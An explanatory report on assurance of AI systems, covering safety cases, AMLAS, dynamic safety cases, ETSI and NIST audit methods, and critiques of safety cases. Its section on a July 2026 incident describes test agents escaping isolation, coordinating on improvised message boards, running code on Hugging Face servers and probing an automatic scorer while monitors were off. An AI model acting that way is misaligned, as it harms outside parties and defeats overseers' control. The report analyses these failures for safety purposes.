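A safety requirement turns a hazard into something a developer can build and a tester can check. If the hazard is wrong advice about a child's fever, the requirement might be that "the chatbot shall pass any question about a child under five to a nurse". In some industries, the required rigour depends on the risk. Car makers use a standard scale of safety integrity levels, so a fault that could disable the brakes calls for stricter work than one that could disable the radio. Feakins and colleagues see a rough equivalent in the safety levels that AI companies set for themselves, though those levels are not backed by an industry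 standard.

Hazards are harder to define for a general-purpose model. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards a goal slightly different from the intended one is a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, which is roughly the threshold Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set for a catastrophe. A model that flatters its users might harm some of them psychologically without coming near that threshold. The York engineers do not say who must decide which harms count.

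Extreme harms pose another problem. If risk combines probability with severity, and a model has even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity looks infinite and no probability is low enough. Feakins and colleagues apply the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk owner may accept a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't quite work, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. The risk owner would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and people disagree widely about what that value should be.

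The paper's short worked example concerns a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this ability from training data that is too large for the developer to clean completely, so the developer trains it on human ratings of its answers to make it refuse to help with this. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human ratings can also make a model more flattering, and the risk owner may decide to accept that side effect. At each step the developer records the problem, the measure and the remaining risk.

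Feakins and colleagues then rework existing sketches into a larger diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, the weapons ability and deceptive alignment (a model appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). The argument for controlling these events covers development, deployment and the period after deployment, with evidence under each goal.

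This layout shows a visible gap wherever a developer did nothing about a hazard during training. The example's evidence comes from published research by many different groups, so it doesn't describe an actual system, and Feakins and colleagues say that they chose two hazardous events out of many. It therefore shows what a lifecycle case would look like, but not whether anyone could complete one convincingly for a frontier model.

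### What AMLAS produces at each stage

York has a more detailed method for smaller systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages and 17 activities for assuring one machine-learning component, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. The team does this work alongside development, and each stage ends with a written piece of the safety argument.

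| Stage | What the team does | What it has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out how the component's errors could contribute to hazards in the whole system | Safety requirements for the component |
| Safety requirements | Restates them in terms that a model can meet and a test can check | Requirements for the model, and the results of checking them |
| Data management | Decides what the data must contain, then collects and checks it | Data for development, testing and verification |
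| Model learning | Trains and tests candidate models | A chosen model and its test results |
| Model verification | Checks the model against its safety requirements | Verification results |
| Model deployment | Puts the model into the larger system and tests the two together | Integration test results |

The second stage translates safety requirements from a safety engineer's terms into a machine-learning engineer's. In the guidance's driving example, the car's component must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The model must draw a box around each pedestrian in the camera image, so the requirement becomes a limit on box size that a tester can measure. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

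The hospital could use AMLAS for a small classifier that screens each message before it reaches the chatbot and flags signs of a heart attack. In the scoping stage, the team would establish what else protects the patient. If a nurse also reads every message within five minutes, the classifier could be allowed to miss more. In the second stage, the hospital might require it to miss no more than one in 1,000 messages that show signs of a heart attack. The data would have to include messages from patients who write poor English and from those who mention the pain only in passing. If verification showed that the classifier missed the passing mentions, the team would go back to the data, or even to the requirement. In the final stage, the team would test whether the chatbot responds to the flag.

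AMLAS is much less help with the chatbot's main model. It is chiefly for supervised learning, in which people train a model on labelled examples and then leave it fixed. A language model's answers have no equivalent of the smallest correct box. The hospital also rents the model, so the records required in the middle stages, if they exist, belong to the supplier. The method also involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence for one component.

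### From one component to the whole system

In AMLAS, the team also assumes, without testing, that the component's safety requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the overall system must justify them. If the hospital forgot to consider children in its requirements, the classifier could meet every requirement and still be unsafe for children.

The University of York's answer is a broader argument for whole AI systems, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it considers safety together with other concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it joins the technical and social parts of the case so that a reader can trace one to the other. It is grounded because it draws on older safety practice, including attention to context and effort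 in proportion to risk. According to the university's *The BIG Argument*, the approach combines York's earlier guidance and also covers systems built on frontier models.

For the hospital, the AMLAS case for the classifier would become one branch. Other branches would cover the rented model, the booking software, the staff who take over difficult conversations, and the patients who cannot use a chatbot. This structure is closer to how patients would come to harm, since even a perfect flag is no use if the nurse's screen is switched off. It does not give the hospital more access to the supplier's records, and people would still use a general-purpose model in more settings than anyone can list.

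### Keeping the case valid after release

A safety case that was sound in March can be wrong by June because the system or its surroundings have changed. The safety engineer Timothy Kelly complained in 2008 of "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that organisations file away and never use. The remedy is a dynamic safety case, which its owners keep up to date. The idea predates frontier AI, and Feakins and colleagues treat it as ordinary practice. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI with methods from self-driving cars and demonstrates them on the cyber template.

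The main tool is an indicator tied to a claim. For each important claim, the team chooses something to measure while the system is running and a value at which the claim is in doubt. When the indicator passes that value, software marks the claim and everything that depends on it, and someone has to decide whether the system can continue. For the hospital's claim that the chatbot cannot change another patient's booking, a good indicator would be a nightly comparison of the live permission settings with the approved ones. Any difference would reopen the claim the next morning, whereas the engineer's change in the previous section's example went unnoticed for a month.

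Rare failures are harder to monitor in this way. Suppose 40 patients a month describe the signs of a heart attack, and an update raises the chatbot's failure rate in these conversations from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance of at least one failure in the next month is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, the hospital would need about 300 such conversations, which would take seven or eight months to collect, and someone would have to read them. Rerunning 3,000 scripted conversations after the update would produce about 30 failures the same day, although scripted patients are only a substitute for real ones. The hospital therefore needs both monitoring and scripted tests, and it needs to know when the model has changed.

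Other triggers come from outside the system. A new kind of attack, a complaint, an accident at another hospital or a change in the law can cast doubt on a claim while every indicator stays normal. Somebody has to notice these events and identify which part of the safety case they affect, which is difficult to automate.

### Continuous auditing in ETSI's specification

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), technical specification TS 104 008, makes this sort of upkeep a form of audit. Software continuously collects evidence and updates the verdict, whereas a traditional auditor collects evidence for a few weeks and writes a report on that period. ETSI proposes continuous auditing as a way to meet the European Union's AI Act, which does not require it.

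The organisation first gathers the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system. It sorts them into quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias. For each dimension it identifies risks, turns them into requirements, and gives each requirement one or more metrics. Each metric has a unit, a measurement method and, if there is a pass mark, a reason for choosing it. The software then takes its measurements from sources such as logs, model weights, data samples, configuration files, change records and incident reports.

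The assessment runs whenever the organisation deploys a new model, and otherwise at the frequency the organisation has set for each requirement. A new cycle can also start after a planned event, such as a scheduled review or a system update, or after a warning sign, such as worse performance, a security anomaly or data drift (a change in the data the system receives). The system receives or keeps its conformity status if the measurements meet their thresholds; otherwise, the status must change or lapse.

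An organisation can use the process to assess itself, to give evidence to an outside assessor or to support certification. For certification, ETSI imagines a "living certificate" that the certification body's software could renew or withdraw as evidence arrives. The specification also lets one assessment draw on another, so the hospital's system could automatically check the current status of its supplier's model. That would help with the unannounced updates that worried Lee and colleagues, if the supplier agreed to take part.

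The weak point is turning a requirement into a metric. ETSI assumes that organisations can do this for any type of AI system, and it admits a source document only if someone can derive metrics from it. This becomes difficult in ETSI's own example, where a company uses AI to summarise customers' messages and wants to keep personal information out of the summaries and logs. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers fairly reliably. It is more likely to miss "the head teacher at the village school who had the operation last week", which identifies one person to everybody in the village without giving a name or number.

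Fairness and clear explanations present a similar problem. A program can compare error rates between men and women, but people first have to agree on which comparison matters. It can check that the chatbot gave a reason for its advice, but it can't easily check whether a frightened patient understood that reason. Whether staff would switch the chatbot off on a busy Monday depends on the staff, and logs contain little evidence of it beforehand. ETSI requires organisations to document the uncertainty in their measurements, including that of any AI used to measure, though the documented uncertainty may still be large.

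Reviewers may give too little attention to two rules in the specification. Under the first, the organisation being audited writes its own metrics and thresholds. An outside assessor may have to approve them, but a lenient threshold still produces a steady run of good results. Under the second, if the organisation accepts a risk instead of reducing it, that risk drops out of the assessment. York's method would keep it in the safety case under the name of the person who accepted it. ETSI requires a named risk owner for each system, but a reader who sees only the conformity status would not learn which risks that owner had accepted.

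### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. A safety case written to justify a release would therefore not have covered that model, so the incident is a good test of York's view.

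METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents which should have been isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to the company's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

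The agents were supposed to be unable to reach the internet or each other, but this isolation failed. Other decisions had assumed it would hold. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability, which is much easier to defend if the agents cannot get out. It also did not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

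OpenAI tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents later got out through unknown flaws that a design review could hardly have listed. However, the agents created their first message board in May using access that OpenAI had given them to an internal service many of them shared. METR understands that the service was not designed to keep its users apart. Someone who asked at the design stage what the isolated agents shared could have found this weakness before the first run.

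There were at least three later occasions to check the assumption, as OpenAI sets out in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In July, the leaders handling the security response did not know about the board or its significance |
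| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents that were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the faults it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July |

The agents had a new message board on 8 July, about six weeks after the first sighting. In May the team had found evidence against the claim that the agents were isolated, known in safety cases as a rebutting defeater. Under a dynamic safety case, that evidence would have reopened the claim and every decision that depended on it, including the decision to run without monitors. Isolation was also easy to measure by ETSI's standards, since one message between two supposedly separate agents is enough to show that it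 has failed.

A better document might not have changed the outcome. The on-call staff in June knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. A trigger for re-assessment helps only if the person who receives it has a rule to follow and the authority to stop the work.

The incident also gives some support to the reply from testing. OpenAI believes the agents' improvised communication grew out of training that let them work together, which nobody seems to have predicted. But when the company reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious forms of this behaviour had risen sharply as training went on. So the company had to observe the behaviour to discover it, and could have done so before the July tests began.

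The test itself contained a hazard. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that had a task that may have been impossible, and no good way to give up, kept looking for other routes. OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver of the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and many of them already had the answers. The difference would matter in a hazard log, because hiding the answers better would help prevent agents from looking them up but do little to stop them from investigating the scorer.

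METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the events during training and OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company had reasons to tell it carefully, but it did publish embarrassing details.

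OpenAI's changes cover more of the lifecycle than release alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for deployment, and stronger isolation for tests that run code written by a model. Monitoring is now compulsory whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in this kind of training or in a test, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Such a rule would have given the on-call staff in June much less discretion to continue.

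OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with knowledge of this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform in the next one. The company also plans to evaluate alignment throughout a model's life, including for models it uses only internally, and to have its own AI systems regularly attack the boundaries of its research environment. The technical report's reason, which is consistent with the York engineers' view, is that production environments change quickly, so establishing a security guarantee once is not enough.

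When OpenAI described this in August, it was still building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. The hospital had the same gap at weekends, when its error reports went unread.

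## The view that common security requirements should come first

Standards bodies and cyber security agencies want everyone to start with the same list of basic security requirements. They want this because most organisations that deploy AI don't have a security team or outside investigators to help them work out what went wrong after an incident, as OpenAI did in July.

### Why start with a common list

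Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out much of the case in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which includes a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% did not know.

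DSIT took these answers as a sign that businesses know too little about AI security. Some businesses may have relied on their ordinary security, which also protects much of an AI system. But a business that cannot say what it expects from a supplier is unlikely to write a good security case for that supplier's product.

The British and American cyber agencies, NCSC and CISA, had already made a similar point in November 2023 in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which they wrote with partners abroad. The agencies said that users of an AI component typically lack the access or expertise to evaluate its risks. They therefore want the company that provides the component to take responsibility for the security of those further down the supply chain.

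Buyers also need to compare products. Suppose two companies offer the hospital a chatbot. In their security cases, one company argues that its model resists 200 known prompt injections, and the other argues that an attacker would need forty hours to get through. Both arguments may be good, but the hospital can't tell from them which product is safer. With a common list, it can ask both companies for evidence on the same numbered requirement. DSIT hoped that certification firms would test products against the list and that companies would start to compete on security.

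A third reason is that many failures come from neglecting basic measures, though the evidence for this is thinner. DSIT's risk assessment linked weaknesses in AI systems to poor design and development. It also found that the threats were broadly similar across different kinds of AI, which suggests that one list of requirements could serve them all. But it identified only 22 attacks, and only a few of those were real incidents rather than demonstrations. The OpenAI incident fits the argument only partly, because the shared service was a basic mistake but no list could have included the unknown flaws.

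### From guidelines to a European standard

Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries backed the 2023 guidelines, and the contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, but not end of life. Most of the text describes what a well-run organisation does, in sentences such as "You know where your assets reside". The advice is readable, but it does not separate requirements from good practice.

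DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code with twelve principles and asked for views on it between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Support for including each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. Opinion was more divided on some wider questions, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025).

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
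|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a voluntary code come first and then a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do the actions in the code give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Should the code include anything that is missing? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would the requirements have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

The respondents chose to take part, and many were trade bodies or security professionals, so the 80% is weak evidence of what ordinary AI users think. DSIT also wrongly described the 45% who found the detail sufficient as a majority. Even in that group, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance. DSIT kept the provisions short to avoid being prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide. That guide became the basis for ETSI's TR 104 128, which contains the hospital chatbot scenario.

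Some measures became weaker as they were revised. In the 2023 guidelines, a well-run organisation can restore its systems to a "known good state" after an attack. DSIT's draft required system operators to be able to do this, but after the consultation it became a recommendation. Operators must still have a recovery plan and test it, so a hospital that tested its plan properly would probably find out whether it could restore the chatbot.

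Other measures became stronger. The draft only recommended that developers document cryptographic hashes, short codes that are computed from a file and change if the file does. Developers must now release hashes for any model components they share, so customers can check that the files are genuine.

DSIT cut back the provisions on testing. The draft required developers to confirm by testing that their models perform as intended, and recommended red teaming. Some respondents found this too detailed and noted that red teaming lacked an agreed international framework. Others wanted provisions on ethics, bias and safety. DSIT left these out because the code deals only with security, so no provision sets a standard for the chatbot's medical advice.

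DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* on 31 January 2025, with a new thirteenth principle on end of life. ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code and published it in April. The specification needed approval from national standards organisations to become a European Standard, and TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI* reports that they voted for it. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

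According to *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from Britain's NCSC, one aim of this last step was to align with the European Union's AI Act. That does not make ETSI's standard law. Estonia's catalogue entry for it, for example, lists no related directive or regulation. A hospital can ignore the standard unless a contract or another rule requires it to comply.

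### The thirteen principles

The 13 principles in ETSI's standard contain 72 numbered provisions. Forty-nine of these contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation. An organisation can skip a recommendation and still claim to meet the standard.

| Stage | Principles | Examples of provisions | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Analyse the threats to the system and manage the risks (shall) | Developer and system operator |
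| Development | 5. Track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Keep an inventory of assets and their connections (shall)<br>Use independent security testers (should) | Developer, system operator and data custodian for the inventory; developer and system operator for the testers |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored (shall) | System operator |
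| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Supply security updates where possible (shall)<br>Log system and user actions (shall) | Developer for updates; system operator for logs |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete data and configuration details securely, with the data custodian involved (shall) | Developer or system operator |

Several provisions require one party to pass information to the next. If the model company knows of a security threat it cannot resolve, such as some forms of prompt injection, it must tell the hospital. The hospital must then consider what the threat means for its chatbot and tell its patients. The hospital could use such a warning when deciding what to connect to the chatbot, but a patient with chest pain probably could not act on it.

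The rules on suppliers are among the strictest, and all six are requirements. The hospital must evaluate a released model again before using it, even if the model company has already done so. If it picks a model with poor documentation or security, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add extra controls and share the justification with users. The justification might be that no other supplier offered a suitable model.

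The standard is much less strict about checking. The principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring together contain 15 provisions, 11 of which are only recommendations. The hospital must log what the system and its users do, but it could meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs.

### How an assessor checks a control

The list helps a buyer only if someone can check whether an organisation has done what is on it. ETSI puts the guidance on this in a companion document, TS 104 216, but security assessors were checking controls long before they had to deal with AI. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), written for NIST, the American standards institute, describes three methods for doing so. It was written for assessing organisations that hold sensitive government information, but the methods also work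 for a hospital.

An assessor can examine records, settings and design documents, or interview the people who run or rely on a control. The assessor can also test the control by operating it under specified conditions and comparing the result with what should happen.

The assessor first breaks each requirement into true-or-false statements, such as "only these named roles have administrator accounts", and then marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The assessor must also choose "other than satisfied" when they cannot get enough information, so missing records do not help an organisation pass.

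At the hospital, an assessor checking access control would compare the approved list of permissions with the live settings. The assessor would then interview whoever looks after the booking software, perhaps about what happens when something breaks at night, and might hear about the engineer's forgotten change to the permissions. To test the control, the assessor would use the chatbot's account to try to move another patient's appointment, which the software should refuse.

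ETSI requires an audit trail covering the use and management of prompts, and recommends logging every change to the system prompt. The assessor would examine a sample of log entries. In Ross and Pillitteri's procedure, a good entry records what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out and who was involved. The assessor could ask in the interviews whether anyone can edit the live prompt without going through the usual process, then have someone make a harmless change, such as adding a comma, and check whether it appears in the log. Trying to delete that entry using an ordinary staff account would show whether the log has any protection.

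Disposal is the hardest of these to check, because the assessor is looking for data that should no longer exist. The assessor can start with the hospital's retention policy and deletion records. In interviews, staff may remember copies missing from those records, such as a backup or a spreadsheet of conversations made while investigating a complaint. If the data was on the hospital's own disks, the assessor could test the process for wiping them, but the hospital has no access to a supplier's disks. Before the chatbot closes, the hospital could add a conversation with an invented patient and later search for that name in every system it can reach. Finding the name would prove that the deletion had failed, but the supplier could still have a copy even if the search found nothing.

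### A control can exist and still not work

The general procedures in NIST (2022) are for verifying that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. It is useful to ask whether a security control exists, operates from day to day, and works against an attacker. An organisation can easily have good evidence that a control exists but almost none that it would stop an attack.

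The hospital's rule that a second person must approve prompt changes exists as a control if it is written down and the software has a field for the second name. To find out whether the control operates, the auditor checks thirty randomly chosen log entries. If one change in twenty went through without approval, there is about a 21% chance (0.95^30) that all thirty entries would look fine and the auditor would miss the problem. Software that checked every entry would find it, which is one of the attractions of continuous auditing.

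Even a complete log would not show that the control works against an attacker. Someone might steal both employees' passwords, or slip a harmful instruction into a long, otherwise sensible change that the second person approves without reading. The assessor's test of the booking software has the same limit. The software refused a direct request, but an attacker could hide the request in an uploaded letter or look for a fault that lets one patient's session open another's records.

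NIST's kind of test is therefore only a first step, because the assessor chooses the conditions in advance and an attacker does not have to follow them. The hospital also needs penetration testers to learn how well the chatbot resists attack. ETSI recommends that these testers be independent but does not require it.

Assessors also have a lot of freedom in how they work. Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or items to check, and NIST (2021) describes similar procedures as "a framework and starting point" that assessors can tailor. This flexibility makes sense because organisations differ so much in size and risk, but one assessor could read the hospital's policies for an afternoon while another tested its systems for a week, and both could write "satisfied". That weakens the argument that a common list makes products comparable. The hospital should ask a supplier which methods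 the assessor used and how much of the system the assessment covered.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for chatbots, predictive models, agents and developers. By October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models. ("Super Intelligence" is now the American government's term for AI.)

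### Certifying a company and assessing a product

A supplier may offer the hospital a certificate in place of detailed evidence. Many certificates are about the company rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to direct its work on AI. To be certified, a company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then checks whether it does these things.

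A certificate of this kind is some evidence that the company would notice a problem and deal with it, but it does not show that any particular model is hard to attack. A company could follow its procedures, accept a risk that the hospital would have refused, and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only part of the business, so the hospital needs to check that the stated scope includes the service it is buying.

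In a product assessment, someone examines a particular product and how it is set up. Ross and Pillitteri explain that independent laboratories can test commercial products in more depth because organisations then install them in hundreds of thousands of systems. The same reasoning applies to a large AI model. If a thousand hospitals rent the same model, a single thorough assessment would be better than a shallow one by each hospital.

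But the assessment covers only what the laboratory tested. The hospital adds its own prompt and connects the model to its booking software, and the model company may release a new version within weeks. A management certificate is weaker evidence about the current model than a product assessment, but better evidence of whether the company is likely to test the next one properly. Ideally the hospital would have both, but it would still have to test its own chatbot.

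ETSI's standard includes requirements for the whole organisation, such as staff training and a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and requirements that have to be checked for each system, such as permissions and deletion. If a supplier says it "meets EN 304 223", the hospital should therefore ask which of the supplier's systems the assessor looked at.

### What a completed list shows

An organisation can complete every item on a list and still be easy to attack. Evidence from NIST's procedures can go into an assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case. Ross and Pillitteri give the top claim of that case as "compliance" with the requirements, but the hospital needs to know other things, such as whether an outsider can cancel its patients' appointments. Compliance makes this less likely, but how much less depends on whether the list covers the routes an attacker would use,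 which the hospital cannot learn from the list.

Supporters of a baseline can reply that they never claimed otherwise. ETSI's standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. DSIT presents its codes as a series that starts with basic advice for every organisation and becomes more specific to products and sectors as the risk increases. On this view, a hospital that meets the baseline still has to deal with the risks particular to its chatbot.

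Doing the basic work first is also practical, because a security case depends on it. A hospital cannot write a convincing case if it does not know which systems the chatbot connects to, who changed the prompt or which version of the model is running. Much of this information comes from the inventory and audit trail that ETSI requires. A small hospital that has these records but never writes a full security case is still better off than one with an elegant argument about a system it has not kept track of.

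The reply is weaker when supporters promise more than a baseline. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) called the standard "a robust framework to shield AI systems" from increasingly sophisticated threats. DSIT wanted companies to use security to stand out from their competitors, which gives companies a reason to present a basic standard as a mark of excellence. A hospital manager who sees the standard's number in a brochure may well think it means the product is secure.

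DSIT also expected baseline requirements to reduce successful attacks. This is plausible, since limiting permissions and fixing known flaws are sensible measures in any computer system. DSIT planned to monitor whether organisations adopted the code and whether it had the intended effects. Testing the prediction would require comparing attacks on organisations that follow the requirements with attacks on similar organisations that do not.

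## The view that safety cases reassure more than they inform

Sceptics worry that safety cases falsely reassure even the engineers who write them and the reviewers who read them, though both know the system well.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Even honest people do this, and psychologists call it confirmation bias.

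Suppose the hospital gives two engineers the results of its 500 chest-pain conversations, and asks one to show that the chatbot is safe and the other to find out how it could hurt someone. The first would probably start with the 498 successes, while the second would read the two failures and might notice that both patients mentioned the pain at the end of a long message about something else. That would suggest a new test, which might turn up many more failures.

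Leveson thinks the bias also affects reviewers. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that the regulator ends up with the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence, when it should act as their opponent. A reviewer can check every step of an argument and still miss a hazard that its writer overlooked.

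Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on that list, a contributor knew of companies that put the same arguments for the same equipment to both civil aviation assessors and assessors under a safety-case regime, and saw no sign of a systematic bias. This is one person's impression, and it suggests only that safety cases are no worse than other ways for a company to present evidence about its own product, though all of these, safety cases included, could be biased.

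Some supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who have all worked on safety cases at York, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, reporting that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case without it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Six years later, Habli and other York engineers complained that most work on AI safety cases more or less leaves them until the end of development.

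### How the Nimrod case failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The danger had built up through design decisions in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the loss, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the accident.

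The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in the work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

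BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

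Two sets of reviewers could have stopped this. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

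Nimrod supports Leveson's argument in one respect. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. However, confirmation bias doesn't explain why a reviewer would sign off reports without opening them. Hazard H73 was also already numbered and listed, but the engineers failed to finish assessing it. The accident is therefore better evidence that a document that looks complete can stop people from asking questions than that writing an argument blinds them to hazards.

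Haddon-Cave recounts that Lord Cullen had already heard evidence of similar faults on the railways at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Operators relied on outside experts to write their safety cases, and one former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

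### Greenblatt on what companies will do

Ryan Greenblatt first objects that companies probably won't be able to write good safety cases when they matter most. For an AI that outperforms the best human experts, a company would have to show that even the most capable states could not steal the model, and it would have to rule out scheming (also called deceptive alignment). Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to achieve that level of security within four years, at least without crippling its productivity, and that known methods will struggle to rule out scheming. He also doubts that a company unable to make the case would slow down voluntarily.

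Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* predicts that companies will, by default, write safety cases badly. It argues that "that safety case was poorly done" is unlikely to be compelling enough to make anyone take strong action. This seems plausible. A minister who hears that a subclaim lacks support will probably ask for a better document, but would roughly understand the problem on hearing that a model had helped testers break into a power company.

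His second objection, which is close to Leveson's, is that researchers writing a safety case are trying to argue that a model is safe. He thinks this is bad for their judgement and expects a company's staff to look less hard for evidence of risk. He also worries about tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed. The hospital can check its own tests for this by writing down beforehand what it will do after a bad result; if it would launch anyway with a warning, the test can only reassure.

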